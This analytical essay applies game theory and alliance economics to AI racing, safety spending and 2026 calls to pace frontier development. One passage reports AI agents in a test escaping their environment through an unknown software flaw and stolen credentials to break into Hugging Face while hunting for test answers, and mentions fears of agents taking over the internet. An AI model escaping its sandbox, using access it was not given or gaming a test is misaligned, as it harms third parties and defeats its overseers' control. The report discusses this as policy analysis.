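Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are more hopeful. In their model for the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. Being first is worth more than being second, but AGI is more dangerous if it comes from the accelerated strategy. Both countries see the same benefits and risks.

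Countries tend to accelerate AI development if the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived harm of accelerating. If the perceived harm is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

An example with invented numbers shows why both outcomes remain possible. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. Countries that choose the same strategy have equal chances of being first, and a country that accelerates alone is sure to be first. If AGI comes from the accelerated strategy, each country loses c.

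If both countries hold back, each expects 6. A country that accelerates alone gets 10 − c, so mutual restraint is stable whenever c is greater than 4. But if the other country is already accelerating, a country gets 6 − c by joining it and 2 − c by holding back, so joining is better by 4 regardless of c.

The harm from a catastrophe thus cancels out here too, but only if the rival is accelerating. Tan relies on this point in replying to Abraham and colleagues, and argues that their model describes the period before a race, when each side can still choose whether to cooperate. In Tan's view, the race to AGI has already begun and a rival's acceleration is the default.

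The two results are compatible, and the disagreement is largely about what each country expects the other to do. In the invented example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 4/c. That threshold is 50% when c is 8, 10% when c is 40, and 1% when c is 400. A shared risk of extinction greatly reduces how much trust a country needs in order to hold back, but it still needs some. Katzke and Futerman accordingly call the situation a trust dilemma, in which states would cooperate if each were confident enough that the others would.

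That conclusion requires the states to agree that the danger is real. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each country sees the danger and knows that the others see it too.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They dispute the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does.

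They think this view makes racing look too attractive, partly because a race is itself dangerous. A country that hurries has less time to make AI safe and may provoke an attack from a rival that fears domination. They also list the dangers of deliberate misuse, a breakdown of institutions under rapid change, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Because these dangers rest on different assumptions, doubting one gives little reason to doubt the others.

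The other reason is that winning may be worth less than its advocates believe, because the first country to develop AGI may be unable to dominate the rest. In Tan's terms, this would mean a higher S. If the follower kept 40% of the value instead of 10%, the racing threshold in the earlier example would rise from 12.5 to 50. Doubts about the value of winning weaken Tan's result more directly than warnings about the catastrophe, because the equation includes S but not D.

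The argument about danger is weaker if a rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may then be warranted, but they consider it implausible that a rival is certain to race, since a country can influence its rival through cooperation or deterrence. In 2025, they did not think a race to AGI was under way.

That was easier to maintain then than now. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls the competition between American and Chinese developers a race. But the heads of several leading companies have called for pacing, which suggests they do not see their rivals' speed as fixed.

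### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 offer rare evidence of how much a leading developer will do without an agreement. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay could be longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

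The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and limited the internal use of one model until it had done more testing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that build the models. Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

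The last step is that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment.

Some of these steps probably put the company at a competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. Researchers who move to safety work also stop improving the company's products, and that loss continues after pretraining resumes.

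Outsiders cannot easily judge how much it cost Anthropic. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Investors did not seem alarmed. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours of an AI breakthrough against encryption had spread over the same weekend, so the rise may have had other causes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the company's wider record to be mixed, since it sometimes accepts a near-term sacrifice for safety and sometimes does not.

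The evidence of willingness to act alone is still fairly good. A player in Tan's model that had passed the racing threshold would not voluntarily give up six weeks. But the comparison is loose, because Tan's players make one final decision to deploy AGI, while Anthropic delayed one model in a long series and expected to remain competitive. Its behaviour is consistent with that of a leader that uses part of its lead for safety.

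Anthropic's conduct also fits the distinction between what a leader can and cannot supply alone. Most of its measures improve its own security and alignment, which it can do whatever its competitors do. But it will not give up the race alone. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

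### How much time the delay buys

The six-week pretraining delay seems to have only a small effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days, roughly 6% of the six weeks, from a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

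The main reason is that research continues. Rojas quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work will let Anthropic "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". This is in some tension with the figure of two or three days, but Amodei is describing how much later the next model will be, while the AI Futures Project is estimating when AI will reach dangerous capabilities, which depends on all the research done in the meantime.

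Lifland expects the 14-day wait to cause a longer delay if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, because each new model would start another wait. It would then delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

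Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85.

However, Anthropic also gave its security and alignment teams six more weeks and many more people before training a stronger model, which could lower the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of that effect, and it may be largely confined to Anthropic's own models unless other developers adopt its methods.

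Amodei expects other developers to follow the leader's example. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take more interest in it, according to the essay. If this happened with the November measures, the leader's effort would lower the risk from other developers too. But Amodei admits that setting an example works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety.

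The essay also offers a rough measure of how much restraint a leader shows when it acts alone. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. Some of the difference may reflect caution about an untried method, but a difference like this is what one would expect from a company that values restraint and fears being the only one to show it.

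Lifland estimates that even the longer wait would postpone the automation of AI research by only about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

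## Why large actors may pay for small ones

An international agreement would have to settle who bears the cost. In the five-actor example, the actor with the largest stake paid all of it. Olson called this "exploitation of the large by the small", meaning that large members carry more than their proportional share of a common cost. Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on NATO in 1966, when critics complained that the United States carried too much of the burden.

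### How allies react to each other's spending

A country's reaction curve shows how much it would spend on defence at each level of spending by its allies. The curve normally slopes downwards because an ally's army gives the country some protection for free. This has much the same effect as extra income, and the country can put part of the saving into schools or roads.

Suppose two countries, Big and Little, have the same tastes, but Big has a budget of 24 and Little has 12. To each country, one more unit of defence is worth twice the money it has left for other things, divided by the total defence of the two. A unit costs 1. Alone, each country would spend two-thirds of its budget, which is 16 for Big and 8 for Little. As allies, they react to each other like this:

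Big's spending = 16 − (Little's spending) / 3

Little's spending = 8 − (Big's spending) / 3

Both equations hold only if Big spends 15 and Little spends 3. Big has twice Little's budget but pays five times as much. Both are better off than they were alone, since each now has 18 units of defence, but Little saves 5 and Big saves only 1.

The two could supply the same 18 units in proportion to their budgets, with 12 from Big and 6 from Little. That division would not last, because one more unit would then be worth 1.33 to Big and 0.67 to Little, so Big would add to its forces and Little would cut its own.

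As in the five-actor example, the total is also too low. The best total for the two countries together is 24 units.

A "large" actor here is one with a large stake. If two allies have equal incomes, the one that fears the enemy more will pay a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits.

A large ally might try to bargain for a fairer split by threatening to disarm, but Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies are usually in the stronger bargaining position. The large ally would suffer more than the small one if it carried out the threat, and even if the small ally conceded everything, it would add little to the common force. An ally also can't usually gain by abandoning another to a shared enemy.

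"An Economic Theory of Alliances" finds one exception to the uneven split between large and small allies. In an all-out war, a country may want so much defence that it doesn't cut back when an ally does more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces grew. If governments came to fear AI as much as they fear such a war, they might divide the cost of protection more evenly, though they would still spend too little in total.

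### The NATO test

If the theory is right, larger allies should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product (GNP) in 1964 and by the share of it that went to defence. These are eight of them:

| Country | GNP ($ billion) | Defence budget as share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0% |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5% |
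| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0% |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1% |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7% |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3% |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7% |

The rank correlation across all 14 was 0.49, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.635 in the 1960 data, and differences in income per person did not explain the pattern.

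With so few countries, removing one can change the correlation a great deal. Excluding the United States lowers the 1964 correlation to about 0.36, which is no longer significant, while excluding Portugal raises it to about 0.73.

NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, provides better evidence. Each ally paid for its own forces, but the members split infrastructure costs by negotiated, fixed percentages, so a country that wanted another pipeline paid only part of its cost. In 1960 the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and accounted for about 74% of their military spending, but just 37% of infrastructure costs. The smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income for infrastructure than the larger ones did.

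The comparison is imperfect because the facilities were all in continental Europe, and the host countries kept them and earned foreign currency from their construction. But it suggests that the uneven burden came from the way allies paid, and could change if they paid differently.

Evidence from outside NATO was mixed. Among 97 United Nations members, larger economies came closer to paying their full assessments in 1961, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, the link between a donor's size and its generosity was strong in one set of data but weaker and not statistically significant in another, so Olson and Zeckhauser left the question open.

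### When defence also serves the country that pays

Portugal was poor, but its defence burden was second only to that of the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO, although the extra troops may also have strengthened the alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies free-ride less when military spending also brings them private benefits. Allies that distrust one another may therefore end up with larger combined forces than allies in perfect harmony.

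From the 1970s the economist Todd Sandler and others built this idea into the joint-product model, in which one defence budget produces several kinds of benefit. A nuclear arsenal deters attacks on every ally. Tanks and troops mainly protect the border where they stand, and a longer border spreads them more thinly. Other forces benefit only the country that pays for them, for example by putting down a rebellion or helping after a flood. The larger the share of the benefit that goes only to the country paying, the less that country gains by leaving the spending to its allies.

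Later data fit this version better. Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that the link between an ally's size and its defence burden faded after the mid-1960s. They connected this to NATO's new strategy of flexible response, which relied less on American nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. Those forces gave each ally more protection of its own.

The old ranking has since broken down further. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion and puts American defence spending at 3.22% of gross domestic product (GDP), about a third of the 1964 share. NATO estimates that Poland and Lithuania, which both border Russian territory, spent about 4.5% and about 4% of GDP respectively in 2025. Olson and Zeckhauser expected a country near the enemy to value defence more. However, a theory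 that explains every high spender by a high stake predicts little unless someone can measure the stake separately.

Another reply is that large members get influence for their money, so they are not exploited. Olson and Zeckhauser accepted that an ally may supply extra forces in return for more say over the alliance's policy. They did not think this overturned their result, because an ally that gets the policy it wants values the alliance more and so spends even more on it. But if the large member values influence for its own sake, part of its spending buys that influence rather than subsidizing the others.

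### What governments spend on AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The institutes' findings are largely a public good, so Olson and Zeckhauser's model suggests that the United States would pay the most, even in proportion to its size, because it has the largest economy and most of the leading companies.

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's current budget at $11 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. A bill in Congress would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that figure insufficient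 and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to spend £66 million on the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The Treasury added another £120 million in October (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), and at the same exchange rate £60 million is about $80 million. Canada, whose economy is smaller than Britain's, committed C$50 million over five years to its own institute in 2024.

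The table divides these sums by GDP, taken as roughly $32 trillion for the United States, $4 trillion for Britain and $2.3 trillion for Canada.

| Institute budget | $ million a year | Dollars per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | 11 | 0.34 |
| United States, 2027 request | 28 | 0.88 |
| United States, withdrawn amendment | 100 | 3.10 |
| United Kingdom, 2026/27, before the extra £120 million | 80 | 20 |
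| Canada, yearly average | 7 | 3 |

Britain spends about seven times as much as the United States, and more than 50 times as much relative to GDP. The United States would have to spend about $640 million a year to match the British share. The gap is even wider relative to the size of the industry, since private investment in American AI in 2024 was 24 times as large as in British AI, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

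The European Union, China and Japan are harder to rank because the budgets of their AI safety bodies are a poor measure of public spending on AI safety. The EU's AI Office combines safety work with enforcing the AI Act. China's counterpart is a network of existing universities and institutes, and Japan's institute is part of an older agency and works with several ministries.

So the two clearest cases show the reverse of NATO's pattern in 1964. Lack of money can't explain this, since the proposed American defence bill is nearly 100,000 times CAISI's budget.

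One possible explanation is that CAISI's budget is only a small part of American spending on AI safety. Congress gave NIST $55 million for all its AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, which is still less than the British institute receives. American companies spend much more on testing and securing their own models. Including their spending would probably put the United States back in first place, but that spending reflects the companies' willingness to pay, not the government's.

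Private benefits seem to explain more of the British figure. HM Treasury presents the AI package as a way to reassure investors, reduce dependence on foreign technology and make Britain a world leader in AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models at a new British biosecurity laboratory, to which the government is contributing £100 million. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but they are still a considerable return on Britain's reputation for expertise.

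Britain may also be buying influence. Its AI Security Institute tests powerful models before their release, and most of those models belong to American companies that Britain can't easily control. The US government has other ways to get these companies' attention, so a middle-sized country may gain more than a superpower from paying for a good testing team. This reverses the usual reply about NATO, in which the larger member pays for influence.

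American officials also justify their own institute, CAISI, by its benefits to the United States. Gates and Szakal's request would expand it to promote American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and examine Chinese models. Some of that work would protect other countries, but some would only help the United States compete with them.

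The ranking could change quickly, since a $100 million budget would have put the American institute ahead of the British one before the October increase, and that sum is negligible for either economy. Governments could also fund a joint programme instead of separate ones. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested fixing each ally's percentage and leaving the total open. A country that paid 10% of a joint testing programme would then have a much better reason to ask for a larger one, because every dollar it added would bring nine from the others.

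### Which companies give their safety work away

Some developers publish safety tools and test results that their rivals can use. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying what happens inside its open models. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour in its own and other companies' models. OpenAI and Meta have published models that help developers filter harmful content. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models.

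Other developers have contributed less, or later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek explained in detail how it had trained the model but wrote almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations.

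Size doesn't explain this record very well. Meta and Google earned far more than Anthropic and OpenAI throughout the period, but Meta did not publish more safety research than Anthropic. Private benefits and the beliefs of a company's leaders probably matter more. Meta's filters, for example, made its free models easier for other businesses to adopt.

Published work is also an imperfect measure of safety effort, because outsiders can read a company's research papers but can't see how well it guards its data centres. Risk reports are weaker evidence of a company's generosity than they were, because California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026.

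### When the large put the small at risk

NATO's members faced a danger from outside the alliance, but the countries that could pay the most for AI safety are also home to the companies creating most of the risk. These countries may therefore be exploiting smaller ones rather than being exploited by them.

Suppose faster development would earn actor 1 a profit of 60 and cause an expected loss of 100, which falls on the five actors in proportion to their stakes. Actor 1 bears 50 of the loss and gains 10 overall. The other four lose 50 between them and get nothing in return. If actor 1 then pays for some safety work, the others are free-riding on its effort, but they would have needed less protection if actor 1 had developed AI more slowly.

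The real incentives could be more lopsided than this. The United States has about a quarter of the world's economic output and about 4% of its people. A government that counted only American deaths would ignore roughly 96% of the deaths in a catastrophe that killed everyone. People in small countries also stand to benefit from AI, through better medicine for instance, but they have very little say in how much risk to accept for it.

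The two kinds of exploitation can occur together. A small country may contribute nothing to AI safety and still bear a risk it never agreed to. Olson and Zeckhauser warned against drawing moral conclusions from their model. They thought lecturing small allies about fair shares would achieve little, because a small country's low contribution follows from its interests.

They suggested that small allies could form a union, which would have a larger stake than any of them alone. In the five-actor example, actors 2 to 5 have a combined stake of 50, the same as actor 1's, so acting as one they would be willing to supply 50 units alone. Total effort would stay at 50 unless the union and actor 1 agreed to do more, but that agreement would be easier to reach. If the two sides were splitting the 50 units evenly and both doubled their effort, each would supply 25 more units and gain extra safety worth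 about 35 units to it.

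## Cooperation among a few leading firms and powers

Each side would have a reason to break an agreement like the one between actor 1 and the union of smaller actors. Once each side supplies 50 units, either could go back to 25, saving 25 and giving up safety worth only about 14 to it. Each has a reason to keep the agreement only if it expects the other side to notice a cut and respond.

Cooperation is much easier to expect in a small group than in a latent group, one so large that no single member's choice noticeably affects the others. If one of five frontier developers skips its safety tests, the other four may well find out and can speed up in response.

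### How repetition makes restraint possible

Leading AI companies compete again with every new model. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, none of them can risk slowing down alone, but that may be true only of a single round.

Suppose two developers decide in each round whether to hold back or race.

- If both hold back, each gets R = 3.
- If both race, each gets P = 1.
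- If only one races, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round both race. Over many rounds, each can hold back until the other races, then race in every round after that. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. It is less than 1 because companies prefer profits sooner and because the competition may end before the next round.

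If the other developer follows the rule, the two options are worth:

Holding back: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Racing: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In general, δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P).

Now suppose cheating goes undetected for three rounds. The cheater collects 5 three times before its payoff drops to 1, and the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.79. If each round brings a 30% chance that the competition ends, δ can't exceed 0.7, so restraint could survive if cheating were detected immediately, but not if it stayed hidden for three rounds. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark point out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

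Racing forever is a harsh response, and a company might trigger it if it mistook a rival's clever idea for a broken promise. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that some forgiveness can keep one error from starting a cycle of distrust. With these payoffs, two rounds of racing followed by a return to restraint are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least about 0.62.

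Repetition also reduces how much trust the developers need at the start. If δ is 0.9, starting with restraint is worth 30 if the rival follows the rule and 9 if it always races. Racing from the start is worth 14 against the first kind of rival and 10 against the second. A developer should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 6% likely to follow the rule. If δ is 0.6, that threshold rises to 50%.

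### When the race has a finish line

The result depends on there being a next round. If both developers know which round is the last, both will race in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Restraint in the second-to-last round therefore earns no reward, so they race in that one too, and by the same reasoning they race in every earlier round.

A decisive prize has a similar effect even if nobody knows when the race will end. Suppose a developer that cheats has a probability q of gaining a permanent lead, which gives it 5 in every later round whatever its rival does. Otherwise the rival catches up and both race. Restraint then holds only if

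δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q).

If q is 25%, δ must be at least 0.67 for restraint to hold. If q is 50% or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The danger of the technology could make restraint possible again by making a permanent lead less valuable. If q is 50% but a permanent lead is worth 3 a round instead of 5, restraint holds when δ is at least 0.67.

In 2019, Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, thought the case for a definite finish line was speculative. They thought companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as in many other industries, but added that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round of competition.

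That possibility looks more serious now that AI does much of the work of building new AI. In the full version of this, which companies call recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and train their own successors. A company that kept going while others paused might then turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

### The calls for pacing, June to September 2026

Anthropic published Favaro and Clark's essay on 4 June 2026, when its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They thought a company that paused alone would mainly change who was in front, but they expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement would need companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions,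 and someone to decide when those conditions had been met.

That week, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) took a different position. It argued that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. It proposed that the American testing centre, CAISI, evaluate the most capable models before release but have no power to block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

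The two companies' positions soon moved closer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that on 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, from the campaign group ControlAI, objects that none of OpenAI's positions obliged it to change course.

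On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

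The incident made the danger more concrete, but it also showed a difficulty in punishing defectors. Askell and colleagues had warned that a company might neglect safety unintentionally, and here the developer took longer than its victim to work out what had happened. Rivals that wanted to punish a broken promise would have to distinguish it from an accident.

A week later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

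John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Abraham and colleagues had named common knowledge as a condition for restraint between countries. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites the growing speed of AI-assisted research and the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, if more capable, could take over the entire internet. The essay sets out three steps:

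1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that others can check whether they keep their commitments. Anthropic promised to do this alone.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

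Companies would continue to train new models under this plan. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, who had not joined earlier calls, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that afternoon and Hassabis that evening, though Hassabis added that the details needed working through. None of the three said how much their companies would slow down.

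### Who was waiting for whom

Most of these offers depended on what someone else did.

| Party | What it offered to do alone | What it made conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Research ways to verify a slowdown | Slowing or pausing, if others near the frontier verifiably did so |
| OpenAI, June | Continue its own safety work | Decisions about the industry's pace, which it left to democratic governments |
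| Employees, July | Nothing immediate | Any future slowdown, which needed tools developed with US government support |
| Amodei, September | Admit outside evaluators | Limits on speed, which needed other companies, legal support from government and a lead over China |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September | No specific slowdown | They endorsed Amodei's direction without stating terms |

Conditions like these don't prove bad faith, since restraint in the repeated game lasts because each developer holds back only while the other does. But in that game both developers start by holding back, whereas in 2026 the companies were waiting for each other and for the US government. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

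### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of safety effort. Companies that do this can still compete in other ways.

- High trust means confidence that the others will cooperate. It probably rose in September, when four rival leaders publicly agreed within nine hours. But they agreed on a direction without a timetable, and the White House accord signed that month doesn't limit speed either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence.
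- Shared upside is the value of everyone cooperating. This has grown, in Amodei's view, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from. A slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, but another year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.
- Low exposure means losing little by cooperating when others don't. Conditions here are poor. The leading American companies are only months apart, and Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a company that slows down alone could lose investors as well as customers.
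- Low advantage means gaining little by racing while others cooperate. This also looks unfavourable, since a company may use a small lead in AI-assisted research to build a larger one. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can sometimes do better by copying the leader's research, which would weaken the incentive to race.
- Shared downside means that everyone expects to suffer if nobody cooperates. Among the companies' own researchers this belief is strong. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

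Joint restraint has therefore become more attractive, while holding back alone still puts a developer at a disadvantage. This fits the conditions attached to most of the offers. In the game, a lower payoff from mutual racing has the same effect. If P fell from 1 to −3 and nothing else changed, the required discount factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, but a developer holding back alone would still lose the round.

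### The antitrust suit and the argument over a waiver

Economists also use the repeated game to explain how a few firms keep prices high without a written contract. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent this, and a joint slowdown in AI development can look like an agreement to restrict output.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, and they cite the July statement as an earlier sign. Public declarations that help rivals trust one another may therefore also help a plaintiff argue that the rivals conspired.

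According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They want competition to keep each company accountable. Askell and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it will. A price war usually benefits customers, but a race to cut safety can harm people who never bought the product, and neither the companies nor their customers bear all of that harm.

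Amodei had asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

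Part of the disagreement may come from treating all cooperation alike. In its June proposal, OpenAI asked for legal certainty about sharing information on threats, test methods and incidents. Sharing this information need not make anyone's product worse. An agreement to limit the speed of development is harder to defend because its purpose is to slow improvement. Government could avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself, since the companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

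### China and the incident hotline

Even a lawful agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. If they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Ahmed estimates that Chinese models may be as much as nine months behind, which would let American companies slow down by a total of at most nine months, and by less if they wanted to keep some of their lead.

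The two governments can notice and respond to each other's actions, so the repeated game applies to them too. But the conditions for cooperation are worse than among American companies, because each government has more to fear from a permanent lead by the other and neither can easily look inside the other's data centres. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement. They note, however, that such arrangements took decades to build, and they think there will not be that much time for AI.

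In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. It leaves the payoffs from racing unchanged because it doesn't limit the speed of AI development, but it can help prevent mistakes. If escaped agents from an American company broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington explained quickly. A record of honest calls could also build some trust. However, a government can use the hotline only for incidents it knows about and is willing to admit, and China's concealment of SARS shows how strong the temptation to stay silent can be.

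Chinese observers have also noticed who is asking for restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its June essay.

### Whether the calls serve the companies that made them

Many American critics share that suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf welcomes Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei gave it. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale. On this view, a slowdown would let the leader keep its lead at lower cost.

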